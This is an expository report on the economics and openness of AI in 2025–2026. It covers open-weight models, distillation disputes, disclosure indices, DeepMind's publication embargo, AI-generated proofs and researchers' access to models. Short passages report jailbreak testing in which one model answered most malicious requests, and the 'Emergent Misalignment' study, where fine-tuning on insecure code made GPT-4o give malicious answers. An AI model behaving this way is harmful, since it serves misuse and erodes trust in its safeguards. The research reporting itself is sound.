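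The trap is narrow in this example because the law does harm only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range that Xu and colleagues studied. If *k* is 0.25 instead of 0.26, the same law raises the total benefit from 145.4 to 154.2. In an extension of the model, the trap can disappear when the customer's experience is also useful with the rival's AI model. The result gives regulators a good reason to think about prices when they require disclosure, but it is weak evidence against requiring it.

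Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. If a government pays part of the customer's fee, a developer that would have charged little may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. Merging the developer with its customer removes the fee between them, which helps when the flywheel is strong but can do harm when it is weak, because the merger ties the customer to one model even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

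Xu and colleagues assume that the AI models are equally capable and that developers earn money only from fees. Their analysis fits Alibaba, their example, fairly well, because the company both releases Qwen and charges for running it. The analysis leaves out the advertising revenue that made it cheap for Meta to release its weights, and the quality lead that lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge high prices.

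### How far behind, and how widely used

Open models have come close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight model was on average about three months behind the best closed one. In July 2026, K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so by this measure the gap was a matter of weeks.

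American open models are further behind in coding. In results Meta published and Riley reported, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind K3, which scored 85, and also behind the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open beat all three on a test of using software tools. On JobBench, a test of longer tasks, it scored 61.8, about twice as much as Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

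Meta chose which tests to report. Azoulay and colleagues had warned against taking claims of parity at face value, because an open model can match a closed one on narrow tasks and still be worse at unfamiliar ones. These tests also cover only models that outsiders can use, so they leave out any stronger model a company keeps private.

Estimates of how much people use open models differ widely, but most of the difference comes from what people count.

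| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, 2025 average | About 20 percent open | Companies that buy directly from a developer |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, late 2025 | About a third open | The same |
| Large companies' AI work, mid-2025 | 13 percent open | Individuals and most small developers |
| Llama downloads by August 2024 | Nearly 350 million | Whether anyone used the files |

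The 20 percent figure comes from Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's "The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy" (2025), the estimate of a third comes from OpenRouter, and the survey of large companies comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily switch models and compare prices, so they probably use open models more than most buyers do. Neither OpenRouter nor Menlo can see much of what people run on their own computers, and running models there is one of the main reasons to download weights.

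Revenue is split far more unevenly than tokens. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much per token. If open models handle 20 percent of the tokens and closed models handle the other 80 percent at six times the price, open models earn 0.2 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 4 percent of the revenue. So open models could be popular with developers and still bring their makers very little money. Nearly all these figures are from before K3, and the open share may well have grown since.

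### How investors reacted

If free models threaten the companies that sell access, investors might react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren tested this using interest rates on US government bonds. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that long-term rates fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open.

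The study followed rates from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and compared them with the general trend. The rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The gap between the two was 0.27 to 0.30 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the trend. Across all 47 releases, the effects roughly cancel out.

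Open models also tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many are Chinese. Björkegren split the releases by test score, distance from the best model and country, but none of these explained the pattern as well as the license did. Closed models may lead investors to expect that a few rich companies will take the gains, while open models let many more companies invest and borrow. But higher rates could also mean that investors expect faster growth or greater danger.

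The main weakness is the small sample. The 47 releases each have a window of 31 trading days, which adds up to 1,457 days in a period of only about 700, so an average day falls into about two windows. The method relies on the assumptions that the effects of overlapping releases simply add up and that companies do not time their releases around anything else that moves interest rates. The evidence on the share prices of American technology companies, which would show more about who gains from free weights, was too noisy to support a conclusion.

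### Distillation and the dispute in Washington

Companies that sell access to closed models also worry that customers will copy what the models can do. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The strong model's owner has already paid for the trial and error behind those answers. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it released R1, by training smaller models based on Llama and Qwen on about 800,000 examples that R1 had written. R1's license lets anyone distill it.

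In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The accusations do not mean that the Chinese models are simply copies. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and a tiny fraction of what a large model needs now. A developer still has to train a capable model before the answers are much use. They are most valuable late in training, when the model learns to carry out long tasks and good examples are scarce and expensive. Outsiders cannot tell how much K3 gained from Claude's answers.

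Distillation makes closed models less profitable because a company that has spent heavily on research may see its advantage shrink within months. Contracts are a weak defense against foreign developers who use false names. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, Ars Technica reported.

K3 came out during a dispute in Washington over whether to ban Chinese models. Its announcement had added to a fall in technology shares, and Fortune (2026) reported that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning the cost of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism," according to Scientific American. On July 24, three days before Moonshot released the weights, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies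 and open-source organizations published a letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and let customers avoid depending on one supplier.

Most of the participants took positions that matched their business interests. Companies that sell access to their models lose business when a free model is nearly as good, while cloud companies earn money by running any model that customers choose. The sellers' arguments against open weights may still be sound, because people can remove the safeguards and no company can repair a flaw in copies already downloaded. But these objections apply equally to American open models, so they do not justify banning only Chinese ones. The complaint about distillation is more specific, but a ban would harm the American companies that use the models as well as the developers accused of copying.

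A ban would also be hard to enforce against individuals. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and copies were available worldwide from July 27. As with the license for AlphaFold 3, the rule would mostly affect large companies with lawyers. American cloud companies would stop offering the model, and most businesses would stop using it. Those businesses could switch to Muse Spark Open or Nemotron, though either would probably be weaker at coding.

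### If the sponsors lose interest

The most serious objection to relying on free weights is that companies will supply them only as long as they benefit from doing so. Azoulay and colleagues thought a single company's generosity would ordinarily be "a thin reed," and Meta's actions in April 2026 supported their view.

Supporters of open weights can reply that a sponsor cannot withdraw what it has already released, and that sponsors can be replaced. A company that trails the leaders, like Firm B, has little access revenue to lose by releasing its weights, and there will always be trailing companies. When Meta closed its best model, developers could turn to Qwen and then K3.

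This reply is convincing for models that already exist but less so for future ones, because training costs money before there is anything to release. Firm B would have $0.6 billion a year after its release and could not pay for a $2 billion training run out of that, but Firm A could. As training gets more expensive, the companies that can afford to give away a strong model will increasingly be those with another large business, such as Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia, or those that depend on investors willing to accept losses, such as Moonshot.

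Sponsors are also likely to release less as selling access becomes more profitable. Meta's releases in October 2026 show one way this could happen, with its best model for sale and an earlier one free to download. That arrangement could last a long time, because it costs Meta little and makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to compete. Anyone relying on the free releases would usually be using a model that Meta had already replaced.

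## What AI companies publish and withhold, 2025 and 2026

Companies can release a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it, so the number of downloadable models shows little about whether findings stay public. Researchers have tried to measure this directly, but their results seem to conflict. People publishing at AI conferences were sharing far more in 2024 than ten years earlier, while the companies with the strongest models were disclosing less.

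The simplest measure is how often companies appear in the scientific literature. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of published science, and his co-authors posted the preprint "Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups." They concluded that AI unicorns, start-ups that investors value at $1 billion or more, contribute very little to that literature.

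Counts of scientific papers leave out the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies publish much of their research. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper on its own website, for example, and other researchers have cited it many thousands of times. But a company that publishes its own report decides what goes into it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and has no reviewer to ask for more detail. It is therefore more useful to look at what companies' documents contain than at where they appear.

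### What companies disclose about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and how the company tested it, and 36 concern how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023.

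The fall looks worse than it was, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. They also rely on companies to fill in a report, and six, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not do so in 2025, so the team had to search for the information itself. That probably explains part of Mistral's 37-point drop, though a company that stops reporting has in a sense become less open.

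Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers asked why. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

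Of the 100 questions, the 34 about what went into the model matter most here, since they cover roughly what a training recipe would contain. Many of the others, such as those about terms of use, have little to do with science. Companies disclosed very little about training data or computing power. Only IBM, which scored 95 overall, described its data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise the model, so a high test score may partly reflect memorization.

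Releasing weights did not guarantee disclosure either. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Like most of the high scorers, IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which may want documentation before they buy. The two companies' models are also further from the frontier, so rivals have less to learn from them.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern in Epoch AI's list of important models. Of the 102 models listed for 2025, companies produced 93 and universities only 2. Developers kept the training code private for 81 and released it under an open-source license for 4. In 2020 these two groups were about equal in size. Epoch's researchers choose the models by judgment, so the list represents the leading models fairly well but is a poor guide to the whole field.

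The lack of disclosure also distorts the public record of how fast models are growing. On Stanford HAI's chart, the largest reported models have stayed near a trillion weights for three years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the size of their models, so the chart leaves out the ones most likely to have grown. In 2026, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights.

### Why conference papers became more open

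Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. They had a language model answer questions about each paper, such as whether it linked to its code, used public data or described the hardware. They tuned the questions on 400 papers that people had already labeled and checked a further sample of 160 by hand.

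About 92 percent of the papers reported experiments. Of these, the share that provided both code and public data rose from 11 to 64 percent, and the share that provided neither fell from 29 to 4 percent. The conferences began to require checklists of such details in 2019, but most of the improvement had started earlier, and Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that the checklists sped it up.

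They also estimated how many of the papers other researchers could reproduce. In an earlier experiment, a team had managed to reproduce 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data (86 percent) and 5 of 15 that shared only data (33 percent). In 2024, 64 percent of papers shared both and 27 percent shared only data, which gives

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64.

The same calculation for 2014 gives 28 percent. The trend is convincing because sharing rose so much, but the percentages are based on 22 papers. The group with code and data has only 7 papers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, not whether the code worked. Coakley and colleagues cite a study in which the code ran for just 48 percent of 601 computer science papers that had shared it.

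The two sets of findings are consistent because they measure different groups. The five conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, while Epoch lists roughly a hundred important models a year. Even if every model on Epoch's list had a conference paper and its code stayed private, those papers would be less than 1 percent of the total. The average conference paper reports an experiment that a university can afford, on a model that nobody would pay much to use, so the researchers have little to lose by sharing the code.

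A conference's code-sharing rate also rises when authors who withhold code stop submitting. Suppose companies write 20 of 100 papers and share code for 5, while universities write the other 80 and share code for 60. The overall rate is 65 percent. If the companies stop submitting the 15 papers without code, the rate rises to 65 out of 85, or 76 percent, although nobody is sharing more code than before.

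The share of papers with at least one company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Company papers used to document their methods less fully than academic ones, but from 2018 they documented them at least as well. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers are essentially academic research by people trained in universities, on material that no longer gives the company an advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found that the share of industry-funded papers had slipped since 2020, although researchers were engaging with them more. Academics still build heavily on company research, so they have a lot to lose if companies publish less.

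The conference data also end in 2024, a year before the steepest falls in the Transparency Index. Data from later conferences may show whether authors who depend on companies for money or computing power keep sharing.

### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Papers had to pass a stricter internal review, and papers on generative AI (models that produce text or images) had to wait six months if managers considered them strategically sensitive. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and had updated its policies to protect its teams' ability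 to contribute to research.

The embargo made an existing policy stricter and fixed the delay at six months, about as long as other groups took to rebuild AlphaFold 3. Google had told staff in 2023 to turn work into products before sharing it. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai makes software for scientists, told The Next Web that the new rules made another release like AlphaFold hard to imagine, but DeepMind had already withheld AlphaFold 3's code a year earlier.

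If scientists value publishing as much as Gans, Murray and Stern argued, a laboratory that restricts publishing can expect to lose some of its researchers unless it pays them more.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks the careers of 20,900 AI researchers and engineers through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about 2. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

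The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of how many people want to leave, because it also depends on hiring. A laboratory of 1,000 people that loses 50 a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 600 and 2 to 1 if it hires 100, although its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases. Some of the decline in DeepMind's ratio probably reflects slower growth. Its research and engineering staff have grown about 27 percent a year since 2022, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, both of which started much smaller.

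The timing doesn't fit the embargo very well either. The fall began from a peak in 2023, two years before the Financial Times report. Fortune (2025) published figures on moves between laboratories from the venture capital firm SignalFire in June 2025, two months after that report. DeepMind's engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for DeepMind, and most of those moves must have happened before the embargo had delayed many papers. OpenAI's engineers were 8 times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, so Anthropic was attracting people from laboratories with quite different publication policies.

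Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The Transparency Index rated both Meta and OpenAI below Google, which suggests that those who joined these two companies did not leave in order to publish more. The index is an imperfect guide because it measures disclosure about products rather than permission to publish, but a researcher frustrated by secrecy would be unlikely to choose OpenAI. Some of the 40 percent who went elsewhere may have been looking for more openness.

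Money is a simpler explanation for the departures. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and stock in companies that had not yet gone public. None of these reasons concerns publishing. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Google's models were behind the best American ones and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed two release dates. If an AI researcher earning $600,000 a year valued the freedom to publish at 25 percent of her salary, in line with the pay gap Aghion and colleagues cited for biologists, a rival could compensate her with an extra $150,000 a year, which is small compared with the stock some of these companies offer.

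Being free to publish is also different from being free to choose one's work. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." This is the loss of freedom in Aghion and colleagues' model, and it would have happened even if DeepMind had published everything. AlphaFold was among the most open work DeepMind ever did, but 13 of the 29 authors Zeki counted on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work and joined Anthropic in June 2026. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the authors to other projects in the preceding year.

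Zeki's breakdown by specialty comes closest to a proper test of whether the embargo drove researchers out. The embargo applied to generative AI, so it should have affected departures in that field more than in others. Specialists in language models and in models that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2 percent of the people who left and 15.6 percent of those who joined, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science. This fits the theory, but rivals also pay the most for people who can build language models, so higher pay would produce the same pattern. Comparing scientists whose papers the embargo delayed with colleagues in the same field whose papers went through would help separate the two explanations, but Google has not published the data.

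Secrecy has probably driven some researchers out of DeepMind, and it still annoys those who remain. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they could say in public. But the available figures can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of money and product work. Secrecy also drives fewer researchers out of any one laboratory as its rivals become equally secretive, since those who leave gain no openness. It may deter more people from joining companies than it drives out. Stanford HAI's 2026 report found that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024 and that the additional graduates went into academia, though they may have avoided company jobs for reasons other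 than secrecy.

### Public proofs from private models

In 2026 AI companies began to publish large numbers of mathematical results from models that nobody outside the companies could use. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

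A reader can check a proof without the model that wrote it, because everything needed to judge the proof is on the page, but biologists cannot check the results of Isomorphic's drug engine this way. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) that about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers also came with code that a computer can check.

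Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can confirm every step. The program checks a long proof as reliably as a short one, whoever or whatever wrote it. A human still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If someone wrote "for every number above 10" where the paper says "for every number," Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A human also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. These checks are usually far shorter than reading the proof.

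The remaining 55 percent, about 400 papers, need human readers, and few people are qualified to read each one. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026), which is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

On October 5, 2026, the day before OpenAI's release, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP..." 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could do substantially better, and they used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. The paper shows that *n* to the power 1.9992 is enough. It also refutes a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between every pair of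 points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

The faster method has almost no practical use. For a list of a million numbers, it is about 1 percent faster, ignoring overhead (a factor of 1,000,000 to the power 0.0008). The result matters because it showed that a widely used assumption was false. Anthropic could not have sold that knowledge and loses nothing when others learn it. By Arrow's argument, we would expect a market to neglect this kind of research. But Anthropic had a reason to pay for it, since a famous problem is a good test of a model and a solution is good advertising.

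The old division between open research and closed products therefore works well for theorems. Anyone may use the published finding, and the company earns its money from the tool that produced it. A mathematician needs only the paper to build on the 3SUM result, whereas DuPont's customers could not continue the research without the mouse.

The published proofs are much less useful to a scientist who wants to study the model itself. She cannot find out how the model arrived at an idea, whether its training data contained a partial solution, or how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof. OpenAI is known to have tried about 4,000 problems, with solutions or progress on 372, a little over 9 percent. But the failures, which may be more informative than the successes, are not public, so nobody can tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment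 to see whether a single prompt was enough. Because the company chose what to show, the proofs are rather weak evidence about AI, though they are good evidence about mathematics.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, also criticized OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated maths papers and warned that it could discourage young scholars, according to International Business Times UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). Under the priority rule, a doctoral student who had spent two years on one of the solved problems may get almost no credit for that work. Universities rely on that rule to judge scientists, but a proof from a private model shows little about anyone's thinking, so they may need another way to choose whom to hire.

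### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Companies usually give both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy, and either could explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training recipe. Whether a company publishes details that could not help anyone do harm reveals more about its motives, because a company concerned only with safety would publish them.

| What companies withhold | Could it help someone do harm? | Could it cost the company something? |
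|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, given enough money | Yes, it helps rivals |
| Energy used in training | Hardly | Yes, it hints at the model's size |
| Overlap between training data and tests | No | Yes, it may discredit good scores |
| Pay of people who write training data | No | Yes, through criticism or higher wages |
| Method of attacking current encryption | Yes, at once | Little |

In 2025 ten of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their models. Energy use looks like a commercial secret rather than a safety one, because the figures wouldn't help anyone make a weapon but could help a competitor estimate a model's size. AI21 Labs' 2024 figures were about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations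 per kilowatt-hour. If another company reported using 50 million kilowatt-hours, a reader could use that ratio to estimate about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepMind's rule of 20 training tokens per weight would then suggest a model of around 650 billion weights. The estimate could be wrong by a wide margin, because newer chips do more with the same energy and companies no longer follow that rule closely, but it would still be useful.

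DeepMind's embargo looks commercial too. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, which is embarrassing but not dangerous. They said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is harder to judge, because some weaknesses let people bypass a model's safeguards. Security researchers usually warn the affected company privately and publish once it has had time to fix the problem. A six-month delay would fit that practice, but it would also help a company protect a lead.

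Companies sometimes leave information out for no strategic reason. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers, so a low score may partly mean that nobody did the work of reporting. The test also cannot show that a company's safety concerns are false, since a company might withhold its weights because it fears misuse and its energy figures because it fears competitors.

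The clearest case of companies withholding research for security reasons came on December 5, 2026. In "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026), the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public, and they did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected, and that both companies would switch to them in the first half of 2027.

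The companies withheld what an attacker would need and published what a defender could use, including the date of their own switch. The two are fierce competitors but made the announcement together, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep a lead over each other. The announcement was good publicity for both, but naming a broken algorithm would have brought more attention. The biosecurity argument for withholding AlphaFold 3's code was much weaker than the security argument for withholding these details.

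This kind of secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the finding as they can check a proof, so they have to rely on governments. The Record (December 2026), in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...", reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, considered the discovery new and valid. People who depend on encryption also cannot tell whether their systems are at risk. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

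Secrecy may not protect the public for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and because of the announcement, every other laboratory with a strong model now knows that such a search is worth trying. The reason for withholding the methods will disappear once the vulnerable systems have been replaced. If Anthropic and OpenAI then publish the methods, cryptographers will be able to check the work, and the delay will have been much like the one security researchers already accept when they report a software flaw.

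## What outside researchers can do with released models, 2023 to 2026

Outside researchers can learn a lot by experimenting on a model even when the company keeps its training recipe secret. How much they can learn depends on whether they can download the model's weights or only send it prompts, and on whether they can read its training text.

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, sorted researchers' uses of language models into eight kinds. They read 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. Prompting a model and studying its answers works with either kind of model. Some companies' APIs also let customers train a model further or examine its internal workings, but only in a very limited way. The other five uses, which include compressing a model to run on cheaper machines and continuing its original training on new text,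 need the weights. In the closed-model papers, researchers did almost nothing except prompting. Miller and colleagues picked the 258 papers because they needed weights, so the counts show what weights make possible but not how common such research is.

| Form of access | Testing behavior | Further training | Looking inside | Tracing an answer to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Yes | No | No | No |
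| API with extra privileges | Yes | Limited | Very limited | No |
| Weights under restrictive terms | Yes | If the license allows it | Yes | No |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes, from any saved stage | Yes, at any saved stage | Yes |

### Studying a model through its answers

An API is enough for testing how a model behaves, because testers need only its answers. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around their safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

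Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions depend on assumptions that researchers can check only when the weights are public. For example, a linguist might test a closed chatbot to find out whether a model can learn a rule of grammar from text alone. If the chatbot gets the rule right, she can't tell whether it learned the rule from ordinary text, whether the company's staff corrected it during training, or whether the company adds hidden instructions to every question.

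Some companies sell a fine-tuning service, which trains a customer's private copy of a model on the customer's examples. Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service for "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They could not look inside GPT-4o to find out why. OpenAI's researchers did so a few months later, while outsiders studied the effect in open models such as Qwen.

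### When the company withdraws the model

Researchers who use an API also depend on the company to keep the model running. In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recounts that two researchers, Johnson and Obradovich, then found that they could no longer rerun their own published study, although its data and code had survived. The paper's own experiments used fifteen models between May 30 and June 11, 2026. Ten of them were gone by August 17, and some had disappeared on June 16, five days after the last measurement.

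Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language research published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of those, 7,067 papers, used at least one model that the company had shut down by June 2026. Many papers test several models, and for only 1,348, about 7 percent of the 20,575, had every closed model they used been shut down. That share will grow, because 72 percent of the 20,575 used at least one model that its maker had either shut down or marked for retirement.

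A biomedical paper can come out after the model it used has been retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found that 42 percent of mentions of specific models in biomedical papers were of models that were retired, or are due to be retired, within two years of publication. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Of the 172 papers that used it, 57 came out after the retirement. Wolfrath and colleagues' own method also depends on a commercial model, since they used GPT-4o to read 61,077 abstracts.

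Companies can also change a model without withdrawing it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 84 to 51 percent. Most customers would have seen the same name throughout. OpenAI labels its versions by date, and researchers could avoid some of the confusion by reporting the label, but in Dong and colleagues' sample they did so in only 14 percent of cases. Governments can interrupt access too. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model.

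When a model is no longer available, researchers can still repeat an experiment on a newer one. If the result holds, it is better supported than before. If it does not, nobody can tell whether the original study contained a mistake or the two models differ, whereas a biologist could order the same strain of mouse and check.

### Weights without the recipe

A laboratory that has downloaded a model's weights can run the same version for as long as it has a suitable computer, even under a restrictive license. AlphaFold 3's license allows only noncommercial use, but in 2025 the FoldBench researchers were still able to compare the model with rival models built to replicate it.

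The licenses on recent language models interfere with academic work even less. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the fully open Olmo models, lists their conditions, the most important of which apply only to large companies that sell a model as a service. The license for early Gemma models was more worrying because it let Google restrict their use remotely, but Google dropped those terms with Gemma 4.

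Open weights let researchers alter a model as well as inspect it. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method for editing a model so that it stops reciting passages it has memorized. The main tests used an Olmo model, whose training text is public, so the researchers could confirm that 634 passages the model reproduced were in that text. They also tried the method on Llama 2, but Meta has published only that model's weights and not its training text, so they used a public collection of text instead. They could show whether Llama 2 stopped reproducing a passage, but not whether it had learned the passage from its training data.

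A researcher who has only a model's weights can change a number in the model and see what happens, but cannot find out which text or stage of training produced that number. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent model, but it need not include the data itself.

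Mozilla's sixteen models cannot have included every important release, since the same report praises a Swiss model whose makers published the weights, data and training code. But the sixteen were the prominent models, which are the ones most people use. A model's license doesn't reliably show how much its developer has published. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a license the Initiative approves.

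Scientists are using open-weight models more often, but this is not mainly a turn toward open science. Many researchers are probably choosing good models that are cheap and readily available. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers that used language models. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the open-weight share reached 44 percent in 2026. Chinese families, chiefly Qwen, accounted for about 60 percent of that open-weight use, while the shares of Llama and Mistral fell. Researchers at Chinese institutions accounted for 44 percent of the growth in open-weight use since 2023, although they wrote only about a quarter of the papers in 2026.

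Academics do not always publish their weights either. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 39 percent of the papers it examined on models trained on satellite images and similar data released no weights, even though few companies in this field have a product to protect.

### Models with everything published

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the Olmo models. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), its fully open releases include the training data, code, methods, tests and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

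Released checkpoints let outsiders study how a model learns. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the early training of a small Olmo 2 model to track when particular kinds of information appear inside it. The main experiments, which also covered a larger Olmo 3 model, took about six hours on an Apple computer. Most laboratories could not have afforded to train such models from scratch.

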